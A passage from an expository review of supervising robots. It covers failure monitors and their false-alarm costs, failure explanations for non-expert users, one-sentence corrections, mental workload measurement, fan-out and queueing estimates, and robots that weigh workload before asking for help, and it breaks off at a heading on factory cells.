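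Alarms could also come too late for recovery. Among the 34 recoverable runs, the last recoverable moment was typically at step 64 of 220. One monitor, which raises an alarm when the gripper has not moved far for some time, detected 88% of the 66 failures, but on average not until step 133.

For stopping and starting afresh, the researchers derive the highest false-alarm rate at which a monitor is still worth using:

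$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c_t\,(T_f - t_d)}{\Delta + C_{\text{never}}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $d$ is the share of failures that the monitor catches, and $c_t$ is the cost of one timestep. A failing run lasts $T_f$ steps, and the alarm comes at step $t_d$ on average, so the numerator is the time saved by stopping early. The denominator is the cost of a needless restart, which combines $\Delta$, the cost of the restart minus the time the interrupted run would still have taken, with $C_{\text{never}}$, the expected cost of completing the task with no monitor.

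The formula gives a false-alarm limit of about 1% for the gripper monitor, but its actual rate was 7.25%, so its false alarms outweighed its benefits. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would have a limit of only about 3% with this robot. The conformal thresholds in the Hide-and-Seek tests allowed false-alarm rates of 15 to 25%.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then tested 15 combinations of monitor and test data. Standard measures of detection quality favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 results, but none of the 15 combinations showed a clearly lower cost from acting on the alarms than from never intervening. Monitors did better when robots failed more often. In separate tests on the weakened robots, a monitor modelled on SAFE reduced the cost in three of six cases.

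These results depend heavily on the cost of a failure. In the simulations, every failed run ran out of time, and the researchers assumed that a restart costs ten times as much as a typical successful run. Stopping a failure immediately therefore saved less than a quarter of the cost of a restart. Stopping the robot would have saved far more if it had been about to break something. Using the same alarms to trigger the recovery routine instead of a restart cut the extra cost to between a third and a thirteenth of what it had been, but intervening still did not clearly cost less than never intervening.

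In these tests, the robot never called a person, who might save runs that the recovery routine could not. For the monitor with 9 real alarms and 50 false ones, calling a person at every alarm would be justified only if preventing one failure mattered more than avoiding five and a half needless calls. This assumes that the person always succeeds when needed and does no harm otherwise. The tunnel experiment made a similar comparison with human help, and novices made no significant difference. A designer who assumes that every real alarm leads to a rescue will therefore probably set the alarm threshold too low for novices.

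## What an alert tells the user and what the user can do

Even a timely alert helps only if the user can work out what is wrong and has a way to fix it. For example, a warehouse robot may be reaching for a tin of paint in a tray of tins when its arm stops halfway and a tablet chimes. The worker who picks up the tablet knows the stock but not how the robot works. The screen shows a picture from the robot's head camera, the message "Could not move its arm to the desired object", and buttons to try again, skip this tin, or take control.

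The worker has to infer the cause. If the tin is too far away for the arm, she should slide the tray closer. If it is too close to the other tins for the gripper to fit, she should spread them out. The two situations can look similar in a picture taken from the front. Suppose she slides the tray closer when the problem is the other tins. When she presses "try again", the robot plans a new movement, fails at the same point and chimes again. If the message had also said that the tin was too close to other objects, she could have made a gap first, and the robot would probably have lifted the tin on its next attempt.

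### The failed action and its cause

The message and both causes come from an experiment by Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020), in *Explainable AI for System Failures*. They recruited 45 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them a simulated household robot that fetches objects. Each person watched three successful runs and twelve failures. After each failure, they named the action that had failed and chose a remedy. One group received no explanation, another was told which action had failed, and a third was also told the cause, which the researchers call context.

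Both kinds of message helped people identify the failed action because both named it. But people who were also told the cause chose the right remedy significantly more often, because each type of failure (reaching an object, detecting it or navigating to it) had two possible causes that needed different remedies. For example, people who saw only "Could not navigate to the desired object" had to work out whether the robot was lost or its motors were malfunctioning.

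Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) ran a larger study, *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, which also tested messages that included the last action the robot had completed. A full message explained that the robot had finished scanning the objects around it but could not find the right one because it was hidden from view. The researchers recruited 80 people and excluded ten who had diagnosed every failure correctly before seeing any explanation. The remaining 70 formed five groups, and the researchers measured how much each person improved once the explanations began.

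Messages that gave the cause of a failure helped people identify what was wrong more than messages that gave only the action (p = 0.014) or no message (p = 0.0012). They also helped people choose a remedy, though the paper reports a significant advantage only over no message (p = 0.007). Messages that included the robot's last completed action also did better than no message, but people who received them also received an explanation of the failure, so the comparison does not show whether the history itself helped.

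Full messages were especially useful for faults that weren't visible in the scene. A worker looking at the tray might notice that the tins are jammed together, but she can't see that the robot has lost track of its position.

### Words the user can match to the scene

A message can give the right cause and still fail if the user doesn't know its terms. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, tested this with an online game in which one person writes a robot's request for help and others act on it. Listeners who saw reference information, such as labels on the robot's parts, were called "experts", and those who did the same task without it were called "novices", regardless of their real expertise.

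Across four tasks, experts succeeded in 76.2% of trials and novices in 47.9%, even though the writers knew what information their listeners might lack. In one task, listeners had to connect two parts that had invented names such as "Vornak". Novices tended to do better when the request also described a part's shape or colour. An alert about the paint tin could give its colour and place on the tray as well as its stock number.

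The researchers also tested 24 requests written by large language models. Experts succeeded in 73.9% of trials with these requests, and novices in 57.5%. The novices' figure is higher than with human-written requests, but the results come from separate studies, so they don't establish that the models write better requests. A large gap remained between people who had the reference information and people who did not.

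### When failures recur

A robot that fails in the same way every day could irritate its user by explaining the failure in full each time. *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi et al., 2023) examined this with a real two-armed robot and 55 people who had never worked physically with one. Over four rounds, each person and the robot put sixteen objects on a shelf. The robot could not handle nine of the objects because they did not fit its gripper, were too heavy or had to go out of its reach. Each time, it announced the problem and asked for help.

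The robot's shortest message was "I can't place the object", followed by "Place it for me". A medium version added the cause, and the most detailed one also included the last completed action and a more specific request. In the first round, everyone who heard the short or the detailed version helped the robot pick up an object that didn't fit its gripper. When the destination was out of reach, 2 of 11 people succeeded with the short version, compared with 20 of 33 with the detailed one. Khanna and colleagues think some people understood that the robot could not place the object but put it on the upper shelf instead of the lower one. The detailed version asked people to use the location the robot could not reach, so the clearer request may have helped as much as the explanation.

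People given more detail did not always do better. When an object was too heavy, 9 of 11 people succeeded with the short version and 6 of 11 with the medium one. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the extra information hindered the medium group, but the groups differed by only three people, and everyone in the medium group handled such failures in the last two rounds.

One group heard the detailed version in the first round and the short one after that. When the robot could not reach the destination, 4 of the group's 11 members put the object in the right place in one of the last two rounds, and 7 did in the other. In both rounds, 8 people succeeded in the group that always heard the detailed version, and 2 did in the group that always heard the short one. Starting with the detailed version and then shortening it looks promising, but the groups were too small to show that this works as well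 as always giving the detail. Another group heard no spoken explanation in the last round, after hearing one earlier, and its performance fell. Satisfaction in the first round did not differ significantly between the three versions, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown which one worked best.

### Robots that attempt their own repair

Sometimes the robot can change its plan without waiting for help. Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, studied how people react when a robot does this and explains itself. In one scenario, a user asks the robot to put groceries on the kitchen counter, but someone else is painting the counter and has told the robot not to touch it, so the robot puts the groceries on the table instead. The researchers gave each of 162 online participants one of six household scenarios with four versions of the robot's response.

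| Robot's response | Action judged appropriate | Explanation judged helpful |
|---|---|---|
| No repair, no explanation | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Repair, with the type of problem | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| Repair, with the reason for the problem | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Repair, with reasons for the problem and the repair | 76.5% | 93.2% |

Trust and satisfaction were also higher when the robot attempted a repair. The last three rows differ only in the explanation, so a fuller explanation made people more likely to approve of the same action.

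But when the robot was unable to walk the dogs and opened the back door for them instead, people called this repair inappropriate in 65% of responses. In a follow-up, 24 people talked to a physical robot about repairs that endangered someone, invaded privacy or created extra work. Most of those who considered safety risks wanted the robot to stop and consult them. Those who considered extra work were willing to let it try if a mistake would have only minor consequences. By that standard, the warehouse robot might nudge a neighbouring tin aside on its own, but should call the worker if the tin could fall on someone's foot.

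These were opinions about staged scenarios. The studies did not measure whether an explanation helps people correct a bad repair.

### Seeing the robot from outside

The picture on the worker's tablet shows the tins but little of the robot, so she has to imagine how the arm would reach them. *Cosmic Troubleshooting* (Filthaut, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for astronauts who may one day direct a humanoid robot on Mars from orbit. Messages between Earth and Mars can take so long that the astronauts would have to sort out errors themselves. The researchers borrowed the third-person view from video games, in which the user sees the robot from outside in a three-dimensional scene.

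In an online test, 42 people looked at screenshots of twelve planning errors, such as a target out of reach or an obstacle in the arm's path. Half saw the robot's own camera view and half saw the third-person view. The camera-view group identified the cause correctly 55% of the time and the third-person group 83%, a significant difference. Harmful or time-wasting actions made up 22% of the camera-view group's choices and 11% of the third-person group's, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

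Another 16 people, all staff of the German Aerospace Center, carried out a simulated Mars task, eight with each view. Those with the third-person view reported a lower workload, and all eight said it made them more aware of the situation. Seven of the 16 belonged to the team developing the system, and 13 had used it before. The online participants also had moderate to high experience with technology. The results therefore don't show how well a lay user would do. Even so, a side view of the arm and the tray would probably help the worker, since she would no longer have to imagine the distance between them, though it is less certain that she would then choose the right remedy.

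The software draws the third-person scene from the robot's own model of its surroundings. If the robot has misjudged the tin's position by ten centimetres, the scene will also show the tin in the wrong place. Filthaut and colleagues show that laying the model over the real camera image makes such errors obvious, so a display should include both. The thesis behind the study, also called *Cosmic Troubleshooting*, describes another prototype, a page that guides the user through possible reasons for a planning error. This might suit a lay user better, provided the page includes the real reason.

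### What each response demands

Once the worker has a diagnosis, she needs a way to act on it. The usual responses require different knowledge:

| Response | What the user has to know | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the robot | That something is wrong and stopping is safe | She stops it needlessly or in a dangerous place |
| Approve a plan | Whether the plan suits the task | She approves a bad plan that sounds sensible |
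| Choose from a list | The cause, or what she wants | The right option is missing |
| Place a waypoint | The terrain and how the robot moves | The robot takes a detour or gets stuck |
| Give a spoken correction | What to change, and often by how much and when | The robot cannot turn her words into the right movement |
| Take direct control | How the controls move the robot, and what to do | She makes a mistake that the robot would have avoided |

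The easiest response to give can still require a lot of knowledge. Approving a plan takes one tap, but the worker must know whether the robot may put a leaking tin next to cardboard boxes. Direct control can be manageable if the task is obvious, as it was for the people who threaded rings onto pegs after some practice. In one task in Ekpo and colleagues' game, novices had to drive a robot without seeing which key moved it in which direction. They could succeed if the request named the keys or if they worked out the controls by trial and error, which is acceptable in a game but not when a real robot is next to a shelf of paint.

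Designers can reduce the need for robotics knowledge by letting users give task-level commands, though users still have to know what needs doing. *Continued Advances in Supervised Autonomy User Interface Design for METERON SUPVIS Justin* (2019) describes an interface in which the astronaut plans the mission and the robot works out its own movements.

For the paint tin, a short list of options may be best: "too far away", "too close to other tins", "something else" and "I can't tell". Without the last two, the user would have to guess. None of the buttons on her tablet fixes the problem, but she can fix it by hand. A supervisor in another building would have to send someone.

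### What one sentence can fix

Telling a robot what to do differently seems to require no training. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with robots controlled by vision-language-action models. After a failure, a person watches the video and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a direction, a rough size and a time window. On later attempts, the software adds this correction to the robot's own movements only during that window, and the robot's policy does not change.

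The researchers ran two such models on 90 simulated tasks and sorted the failures into four kinds. In about half of the failing instructions, the robot misunderstood the task, for example by taking the wrong one of several identical bowls. In nearly a quarter, it picked the wrong kind of object. In 5 to 7%, it completed the first step but abandoned the second. The remaining 22 to 23% were movement errors, in which the robot went for the right object but moved too far, not far enough or with the wrong force. The nudge can fix only these errors, because the user cannot use it to specify "the other bowl". This limit comes from how the software uses the sentence. Letting the user name a different target, as in the earlier example with the plastic and metal bowls, could fix some of the other failures.

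The best results came from a real arm after the researchers moved its base. In each of two tests with familiar objects, its successes rose from 10 out of 30 attempts to all 30. With a new object, they rose from 2 to 24. The robot never managed to fold a shirt or stack boxes, which both take several steps, with or without a correction.

In simulation, corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on new ones. The researchers did not test a second attempt without a correction. The robot already succeeded in 93.1% of its runs on familiar tasks, so retrying alone might have recovered some of those 65 failures.

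A correction that fixes one attempt can also spoil another. The paper gives the change in success rate as

$$\Delta = p\,\rho - (1-p)\,\beta$$

where $p$ is the robot's failure rate without the correction, $\rho$ is the share of those failures that the correction fixes, and $\beta$ is the share of successes that it turns into failures. In 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, the robot had failed 9 times. The correction fixed 5 of these failures but broke 8 of the 41 successes, leaving the robot with three fewer successes than before. A user who watched only the failed attempts would have thought the correction was working.

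When GPT-5 mini, a language model that can also interpret images, was shown the same failures, none of the corrections it generated worked, even after up to ten tries. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the person contributes a sense of how large the error was and when it happened. But the researchers wrote the human corrections themselves, and the paper includes no user study, so it remains unknown whether a warehouse worker could write equally good ones. The worker might well manage "a little lower" if the gripper always closed just above the paint tin, but no such correction would help if the tins were jammed together.

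### Explanations that are wrong but convincing

So far, the worker has been able to trust the message. In their 2021 study, Das and colleagues also trained a neural network to write explanations from data about the robot's state. In an office it had not been trained on, the explanations matched the correct wording 81.8% of the time on average. The network had trouble telling "too far away" from "too close to others", a distinction the worker needs. It also sometimes blamed an object's position for a fault in the robot's motor control. A worker who believed that explanation would keep rearranging tins when the robot needed repair.

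In a test with 41 people, these generated explanations helped participants name the cause (p = 0.0005), but the improvement in choosing a remedy was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The paper concludes that generated explanations work as well as hand-written ones because the two groups did not differ significantly, but this is weak evidence with only 12 to 15 people per group. The researchers had also picked the best of ten trained networks by its results on the same office scenes they showed to participants.

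Large language models can produce more natural explanations, but that naturalness may make mistakes harder to spot. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) warns that these explanations can be convincing but misleading, either because the model invents something or because its account does not match how the robot reached its decision.

One remedy is to give the language model information from the robot's own software, such as which objects the robot has detected. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) reports that explanations and suggested fixes produced this way were 78 to 100% accurate in varied tests. A model that interpreted images without this information did considerably worse. Adding definitions of uncommon terms raised accuracy in one test from 78.8% to 92.4%. The model still made mistakes.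 In an early example, it wrongly concluded that the robot had information about a greenish mug because the robot's list of objects contained a green apple. The paper includes no user study, so it does not show whether people would notice such mistakes.

Research outside robotics suggests that many non-experts would abandon a correct judgment when an AI system contradicts it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) tested people who made a choice, saw an AI system's suggestion with an explanation, and could then switch. When their first choice was right and the AI was wrong, people without AI experience switched 40.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% for those with experience. Among people without experience who saw explanations in text, the figure was 73.3%. That last figure comes from a small subset of the data and may not hold for robot alerts, but it is relevant here because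 it covers inexperienced users reading text explanations.

People may also defer to a robot that gives no persuasive explanation. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to believe the robot, and most often assumed that the person had forgotten or overlooked something. This was true whether the robot revealed a little or a lot about its performance. The approval ratings in the REX study suggest a related risk, that an explanation that makes a good repair more acceptable could do the same for a bad one.

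The worker can catch some wrong explanations by looking at the tray. If the message gives the distance as the cause but the tins are jammed together, she can ignore it. She can't check for a fault inside the robot this way, although people in the 2021 study especially benefited from explanations of such faults. A designer could show the evidence next to the explanation, such as the measured distance to the tin and the reach of the arm. The robot could also first suggest remedies that are easy to undo. If it fails at the same point after the worker has followed its advice, it should stop repeating the explanation and call someone who can inspect it.

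## Mental workload: how it is measured and what raises it

The worker with the paint tin supervised only one robot. If she supervised ten, she might have to leave one half-fixed to attend to another. On a quiet day, she might have nothing to do for an hour and then miss an important alert. To avoid both problems, designers need a way to measure how much of her mental capacity the work uses.

### Three ways to measure workload

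Researchers most often use the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. It has six scales:

| Scale | What the person rates |
|---|---|
| Mental demand | How mentally demanding the task was |
| Physical demand | How physically demanding it was |
| Temporal demand | How hurried the pace felt |
| Performance | How well she thinks she did |
| Effort | How hard she had to work to do that well |
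| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed she felt |

Studies combine these ratings in different ways, so two scores with the same name may measure different things. In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) studied a robot that feeds people and sometimes asks them for help. Their workload score weighted mental demand at 40%, effort at 40% and temporal demand at 20%. Because it left out frustration, a robot whose questions were easy but frustrating would have scored well. They also acknowledge that the questionnaire is subjective and that other researchers dispute how to calculate its scores. A single rating at the end of a shift can also miss short peaks in workload, such as ten frantic seconds after fifty quiet minutes.

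Another method is to give people a second task and measure how much capacity they have left for it while working with the robot. The card game in the ThriftyDAgger study worked this way. In *Plan or not* (2014), people solved puzzles while working with a remote search-and-rescue robot. They lost half the marks for a question if they answered it wrong, which discouraged guessing. The researchers also measured robot attention demand, the percentage of a person's time spent interacting with the robot. This measure misses time spent worrying about the robot without touching the controls. Puzzle scores can mislead too, since people can keep them high by neglecting the robot. A second task also changes the job, because it gives a bored supervisor something to do.

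Signals from the body can track workload from moment to moment. Researchers have used brain activity, pupil measurements and the skin's electrical conductance to estimate mental load, and heart rate and breathing to estimate physical load. The equipment is often intrusive. One participant in the feeding study, who has multiple sclerosis, said wearing brain activity sensors would add stress. Eye trackers are less of a burden, but they show where a person looked and not why. A long look at one robot might mean the person is concentrating, confused or daydreaming.

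### Too little to do, then too much

Supervising a reliable robot is mostly waiting, which people do badly. In *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) review evidence that people become less alert even over short periods of monitoring. People also overlook large changes in scenes they are looking at, and overestimate how well they would notice them. When the automation fails, the supervisor first has to work out what is happening, so she takes longer to act than if she had been in control all along. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, which *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) attributes to a lack of engagement, awareness and trust.

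A critical state can therefore overload a supervisor who has done almost nothing all morning. Her average workload for the day would look low.

Some engineers try to keep operators between boredom and exhaustion. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) proposes software that suggests a rest when an operator has been too busy. The length of the rest is

$$\delta = \tau \log(u/u_{\text{opt}})$$

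where $u$ is the share of recent time she has been busy, $u_{\text{opt}}$ is the share at which she works best, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the effect of past work fades. If she has been busy 90% of the time, works best at 70%, and $\tau$ is ten minutes, she gets a rest of about two and a half minutes. A rest does nothing for someone who has been idle. She needs other work between requests, but then every request interrupts something.

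### A display of recent changes

Van der Kleij and colleagues tested a way to help people recover from such interruptions. They trained 22 students to monitor a simulated ship that automatically holds its position with thrusters. The screen showed nine values, including wind strength, thruster power and distance from the intended position. At the end of each scenario, an alarm sounded and the student had to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the ship.

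In half of the scenarios, the student spent about two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated task that took up memory and attention. In half of the scenarios with this task and half of those without it, the display put an arrow beside any value that had risen or fallen significantly within five seconds. The arrow stayed on the screen, so a student who had been away could see what had changed. Every student experienced all four combinations of task and display.

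| | Correct responses | Time to a correct response | Effort rating (0 to 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not interrupted, no arrows** | 80% | 14.6 s | 49.6 |
| **Not interrupted, arrows** | 70% | not given | 52.7 |
| **Interrupted, no arrows** | 58% | 26.4 s | 78.6 |
| **Interrupted, arrows** | 78% | 23.9 s | 67.3 |

After an interruption, the arrows restored accuracy almost completely and reduced effort (p = 0.01). They saved only two and a half seconds, a difference that was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one direction. Interrupted students were still much slower than those who had watched throughout. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that the arrows showed students what had changed but did not help them recall what they had been doing.

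The researchers conclude that the arrows raised workload for students who had not been interrupted, which they had not expected. The evidence for this is thin, because the average rose by only three points and they report no separate test of that rise. They do show that the effect of the arrows depended on whether the student had been interrupted (p < 0.05). The students' comments are more convincing, since they complained that the arrows gave them more to look at and distracted them from monitoring. In the closing section, the researchers contradict their own results by writing that the interrupted students found the arrows more demanding.

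The sensible lesson for a robot interface is to show recent changes when a user returns from another task and to hide them while she is watching. The software can often detect her return, because she has just switched from another robot's screen or opened an alert. It could then show what has changed since she last looked and what she was doing at the time. Van der Kleij and colleagues did not test a display that turns on and off automatically like this. Their scenarios also lasted about five minutes, so they are better evidence about interruptions than about long, dull shifts.

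### Steering the robot or sending it somewhere

Automating more of the robot's work should lower the user's workload, but the benefit can disappear when the task gets harder. Olatunji, Potenza and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver*, asked 20 students and researchers to play caregivers visiting an older person's home through a telepresence robot, a screen and camera on wheels. Fourteen had a technical background, so the group was not typical of caregivers.

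With assisted control, participants steered with a mouse and the robot slowed down near obstacles. With autonomous navigation, they clicked on a map and the robot drove there, but they could take over steering at any time. In the simple task, they found the resident (played by another robot), talked to it and drove back. In the complex task, they checked whether the front door was shut, whether a tap was running and whether anything on the floor could cause a fall. They rated each trial from 1 to 5 on the NASA-TLX scales.

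| | Mental demand | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple task, assisted control** | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **Simple task, autonomous navigation** | 1.53 | 1.47 |
| **Complex task, assisted control** | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| **Complex task, autonomous navigation** | 2.21 | 2.32 |

Autonomous navigation was less frustrating than steering in the simple task and more frustrating in the complex one (p = 0.012 for this reversal). Twelve of the 20 participants switched from autonomous navigation to steering at some point, nine of them in the complex task. Some switched because the robot was stuck, and others because they couldn't tell what it was doing. This suggests that users may well find an automatic system more annoying than doing the job themselves if they have to both watch and rescue it.

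The figures for mental demand are less reliable. The paper reports p = 0.009 for the interaction between control mode and task, but its F statistic of 1.589 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.21. Olatunji and colleagues also conclude that people performed better with assisted control in the complex task. People did rate their own performance higher with assisted control, but 10 of the 20 finished every part of the task with it, compared with 11 with autonomous navigation.

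Letting the robot drive itself also barely improved people's awareness of the home. In the complex task, 9 of 20 participants noticed the object placed in the robot's path as a fall hazard when the robot drove itself, and 8 noticed it when they steered. More than half missed it in both cases, even though looking for such objects was part of the task.

### What draws a supervisor's attention

A person watching several robots has to decide which one to look at, and the robots' movements influence that choice. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) presents software for studying this. It records where a user looks, replays some of the moments when her gaze moved from one view to another, and prompts her to explain why she left the first and what drew her to the second. A language model then searches her answers for patterns, which she can correct.

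Twelve people with no experience of such software watched eight minutes of recorded video of two robots, each shown in three camera views, doing household jobs or searching a hallway. The researchers scored each kind of behaviour by dividing its share of the gaze shifts towards a robot by its share of the time. If a robot spent 10% of the time grasping things but attracted 20% of the shifts during that time, grasping would score 2.

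Fine gripper movements and purposeful actions scored above 1, while driving around and standing idle scored below 1. A supervisor could therefore overlook a robot that needs help, because it may be standing still. One participant reported getting bored when a robot was stuck and paying attention again only when it seemed to discover a new object. Software could detect a lack of progress and alert the supervisor, and designers could keep other robots from making eye-catching movements while one is doing something risky.

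These patterns are tentative. Participants had to talk aloud to the robots, which may have changed where they looked, and they never had to intervene. Each person also watched a different combination of clips, which may partly explain the differences between people. Participants gave their explanations afterwards, and one could not tell whether the replay had helped them remember or made them "fake remember". Zhou and colleagues have not yet tested whether designers can use these attention profiles to improve an interface.

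### How many robots one person can handle

The standard estimate of how many robots one person can look after is called fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits it to Olsen and Goodrich:

$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT}$$

Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time, $IT$, is how long the person needs to attend to the robot.

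Suppose each robot in a warehouse needs help 12 times an hour and each request takes 20 seconds. Each robot then takes 4 minutes of the user's time per hour, so she could serve 15 robots if she never paused. The formula gives the same answer, because each robot works alone for 280 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, and 300 divided by 20 is 15. If the designer wants her to be busy no more than 70% of the time, she has 42 minutes an hour for helping robots, which is enough for ten.

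Measured limits tend to be lower. *Plan or not* reports a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that could not, so each robot took up about 43% of a person's time with planning and 60% without it. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood found that the benefit of adding simulated search robots levelled off at about eight. They suspected this number depends heavily on the task.

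Fan-out is an average, and requests do not arrive at even intervals. The next table shows what would happen in the warehouse if requests arrived at random and took 20 seconds on average, with some taking much longer. It uses a standard queueing model in which a robot stands still from when it requests help until the user has finished with it.

| Robots | Share of time the user is busy | Average wait before she responds | Share of time each robot stands still |
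|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 6 s | 9% |
| 10 | 62% | 21 s | 13% |
| 15 | 85% | 52 s | 20% |
| 20 | 97% | 112 s | 32% |

With 15 robots, the user is busy only 85% of the time, because waiting robots make no new requests. But she has few breaks, and each robot loses a fifth of its working time. Even with ten robots, about one request in nine waits more than a minute.

Waits can be longer when requests share a cause. If the lights fail and all ten robots stop at once, the last one waits about three minutes while the user deals with the other nine, even if her average workload is low. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) studied robots that practise tasks, including one that handles test tubes and needed 42 seconds of help during 1,365 seconds of work. At that rate, ten such robots would occupy a person about 31% of the time. The paper did not test ten robots together, and it notes that this average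 does not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long a robot might wait.

The time each request takes also depends on how many robots the user supervises. In the ship experiment, students returning from another task took about ten seconds longer to respond correctly. If switching between robots added ten seconds to every 20-second request, the user could serve only ten robots at 100% occupancy and seven at 70%.

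Sharing one operator among several robots can save a lot of the operator's time. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), an operator helped simulated or real robots plan how to reach objects on crowded surfaces, either one at a time or four in parallel. Each scene had a limit of 300 seconds, so twenty scenes could take up to 100 minutes one at a time but at most 25 minutes in groups of four. With four in parallel, planning took slightly longer and succeeded less often, and the system waited about 15 seconds on average for the operator's input.

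That exchange is acceptable only if the robot can wait. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) considers automated cars merging onto a highway, each of which needs a supervisor immediately or goes unsupervised. A standard formula gives the share of requests that find all $k$ supervisors busy:

$$B_k = \frac{a^k/k!}{\sum_{i=0}^{k} a^i/i!}$$

Here $a$ is the average number of supervisors who would be busy if there were always enough to handle every request. Together, the ten warehouse robots make a request every 30 seconds, and each request takes 20 seconds to handle, so $a$ is two thirds. If those requests could not wait, one supervisor would miss 40% of them, two would miss about 12% and three just under 3%. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) therefore distinguishes the number of supervisors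 needed to cover a chosen share of requests from the number needed at the busiest moment of the day. Robotaxi companies must choose between these two staffing levels for their remote centres.

### Robots that consider workload before asking

A robot can reduce its supervisor's workload by asking for help less often. Jiang and colleagues report that supervisors had a lower workload with the tunnel robot that had learned when to ask than with one that followed fixed rules. Those rules triggered a request when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in over 12 seconds, or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Training rewarded progress and useful requests and penalised needless ones, but it included no measure of workload. The robot had data on how long ago it had last asked, but not on whether its supervisor was tired or busy with something else.

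Banerjee and colleagues made their robot account for the user's workload when deciding whether to ask for help. The robot picks up food with a fork for people who cannot feed themselves, and it can ask the user which of six ways of using the fork would work best. Asking may keep a banana slice from falling apart, but someone who wants to eat in peace may not welcome a question at every bite.

To predict how demanding a question would be, the researchers ran an online study with 14 people with mobility limitations, 3 occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 people without them. Participants answered a robot's questions every minute or two, either with nothing else to do or while adding numbers or transcribing a video. For each question, they picked from multiple choices, drew a box around a piece of food, or gave an explanation in their own words, and then rated their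 workload. The researchers fitted a model that predicts workload from the questions a person has already answered, how hard those questions were, and what else the person was doing.

The robot asks for help if

$$G > w \cdot WL$$

where $WL$ is the predicted workload of asking, $w$ sets how much workload counts, and $G$ measures how uncertain the robot is about its best action. To get $G$, the robot takes an optimistic estimate of the second-best action's chance of success and subtracts a pessimistic estimate of the best action's chance. Suppose the best action should succeed 70% of the time and the second-best 60%, and each estimate could be off by 20 percentage points. $G$ is then 0.8 minus 0.5, or 0.3. With $w$ at 0.5, the robot asks if the predicted workload is 0.4, because the threshold is 0.2. If the user has just answered several questions and the prediction has risen to 0.7, the threshold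 is 0.35 and the robot tries by itself.

In a study with a real arm, 19 people, including the participant with multiple sclerosis, used three versions of the robot to pick up banana, carrot and cantaloupe. One version never asked for help, one always asked, and one asked selectively. The selective robot's success was 26% higher than that of the robot that never asked, and workload rose 47% less than with the robot that always asked. Both differences were statistically significant. The robot that always asked succeeded slightly more often than the selective one. The selective robot mostly asked about the banana, which was the hardest food for it to pick up.

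The real-arm study did not test a robot that asked selectively but ignored workload, so it does not show how much the workload model contributed. The robot may have done well simply because it recognised that bananas are difficult. Participants also had no other tasks during the test, although the model was meant partly for people who do.

In simulations, when the model's predictions were based on people without mobility limitations, the robot asked questions about 87% of foods and its average chance of success per attempt was 0.67. When they were based on the people with limitations and the therapists, it asked questions about 33% of foods and its average chance of success fell to 0.34, close to the 0.29 it achieved without ever asking. The two groups' average workload ratings differed only slightly, at 0.36 and 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this difference led to far fewer questions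 and many more failed attempts for the people who most need the robot.

The group's average may not suit an individual either. The participant with multiple sclerosis reported little workload with any version, including the one that always asked. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this was because the questions were simple and the person was used to asking for help every day. Such a user might accept more questions if it meant fewer dropped pieces of food, so the robot should let each user adjust how readily it asks.

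## Factory robots supervised by line workers

In a picking cell, a robot arm lifts items from a tote, conveyor or pallet and sets them down where the next machine can take them. In an assembly cell, the arm fits parts together. A fence or a light curtain (a row of beams that detects anyone stepping through) usually separates the arm from the people around it. The line worker who looks after the cell knows the products but has no training in robotics, and often has other jobs too, such as bringing parts and emptying reject bins.

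Most of the trouble in such a cell comes from a short list of critical states:

| Critical state | What depends on the next action | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Failed grasp | A second attempt may succeed or may crush the item | Try again, choose another item or skip it |
| Two items picked at once | The extra item may go to the wrong destination | Put one back or reject both |
| Jam | Pushing on may damage the item or the gripper | Stop and clear it by hand |
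| Misplaced part | The next step may build the mistake into the product | Reposition the part or scrap it |
| Person entering the cell | The arm could hit her | Stop automatically |

Robots can handle some critical states without help. Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving* describes parcel robots that run on software from Plus One Robotics, a Texas company. A second camera checks where each parcel has landed. If the arm has picked up two, it can take one back and hold it until the other has moved on. In another version, the conveyor reverses to send the parcels into a reject bin, and an employee sorts them by hand while the robot keeps working. The reject bin works well because nobody has to decide in a hurry.

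### Automatic stops and the decision to restart

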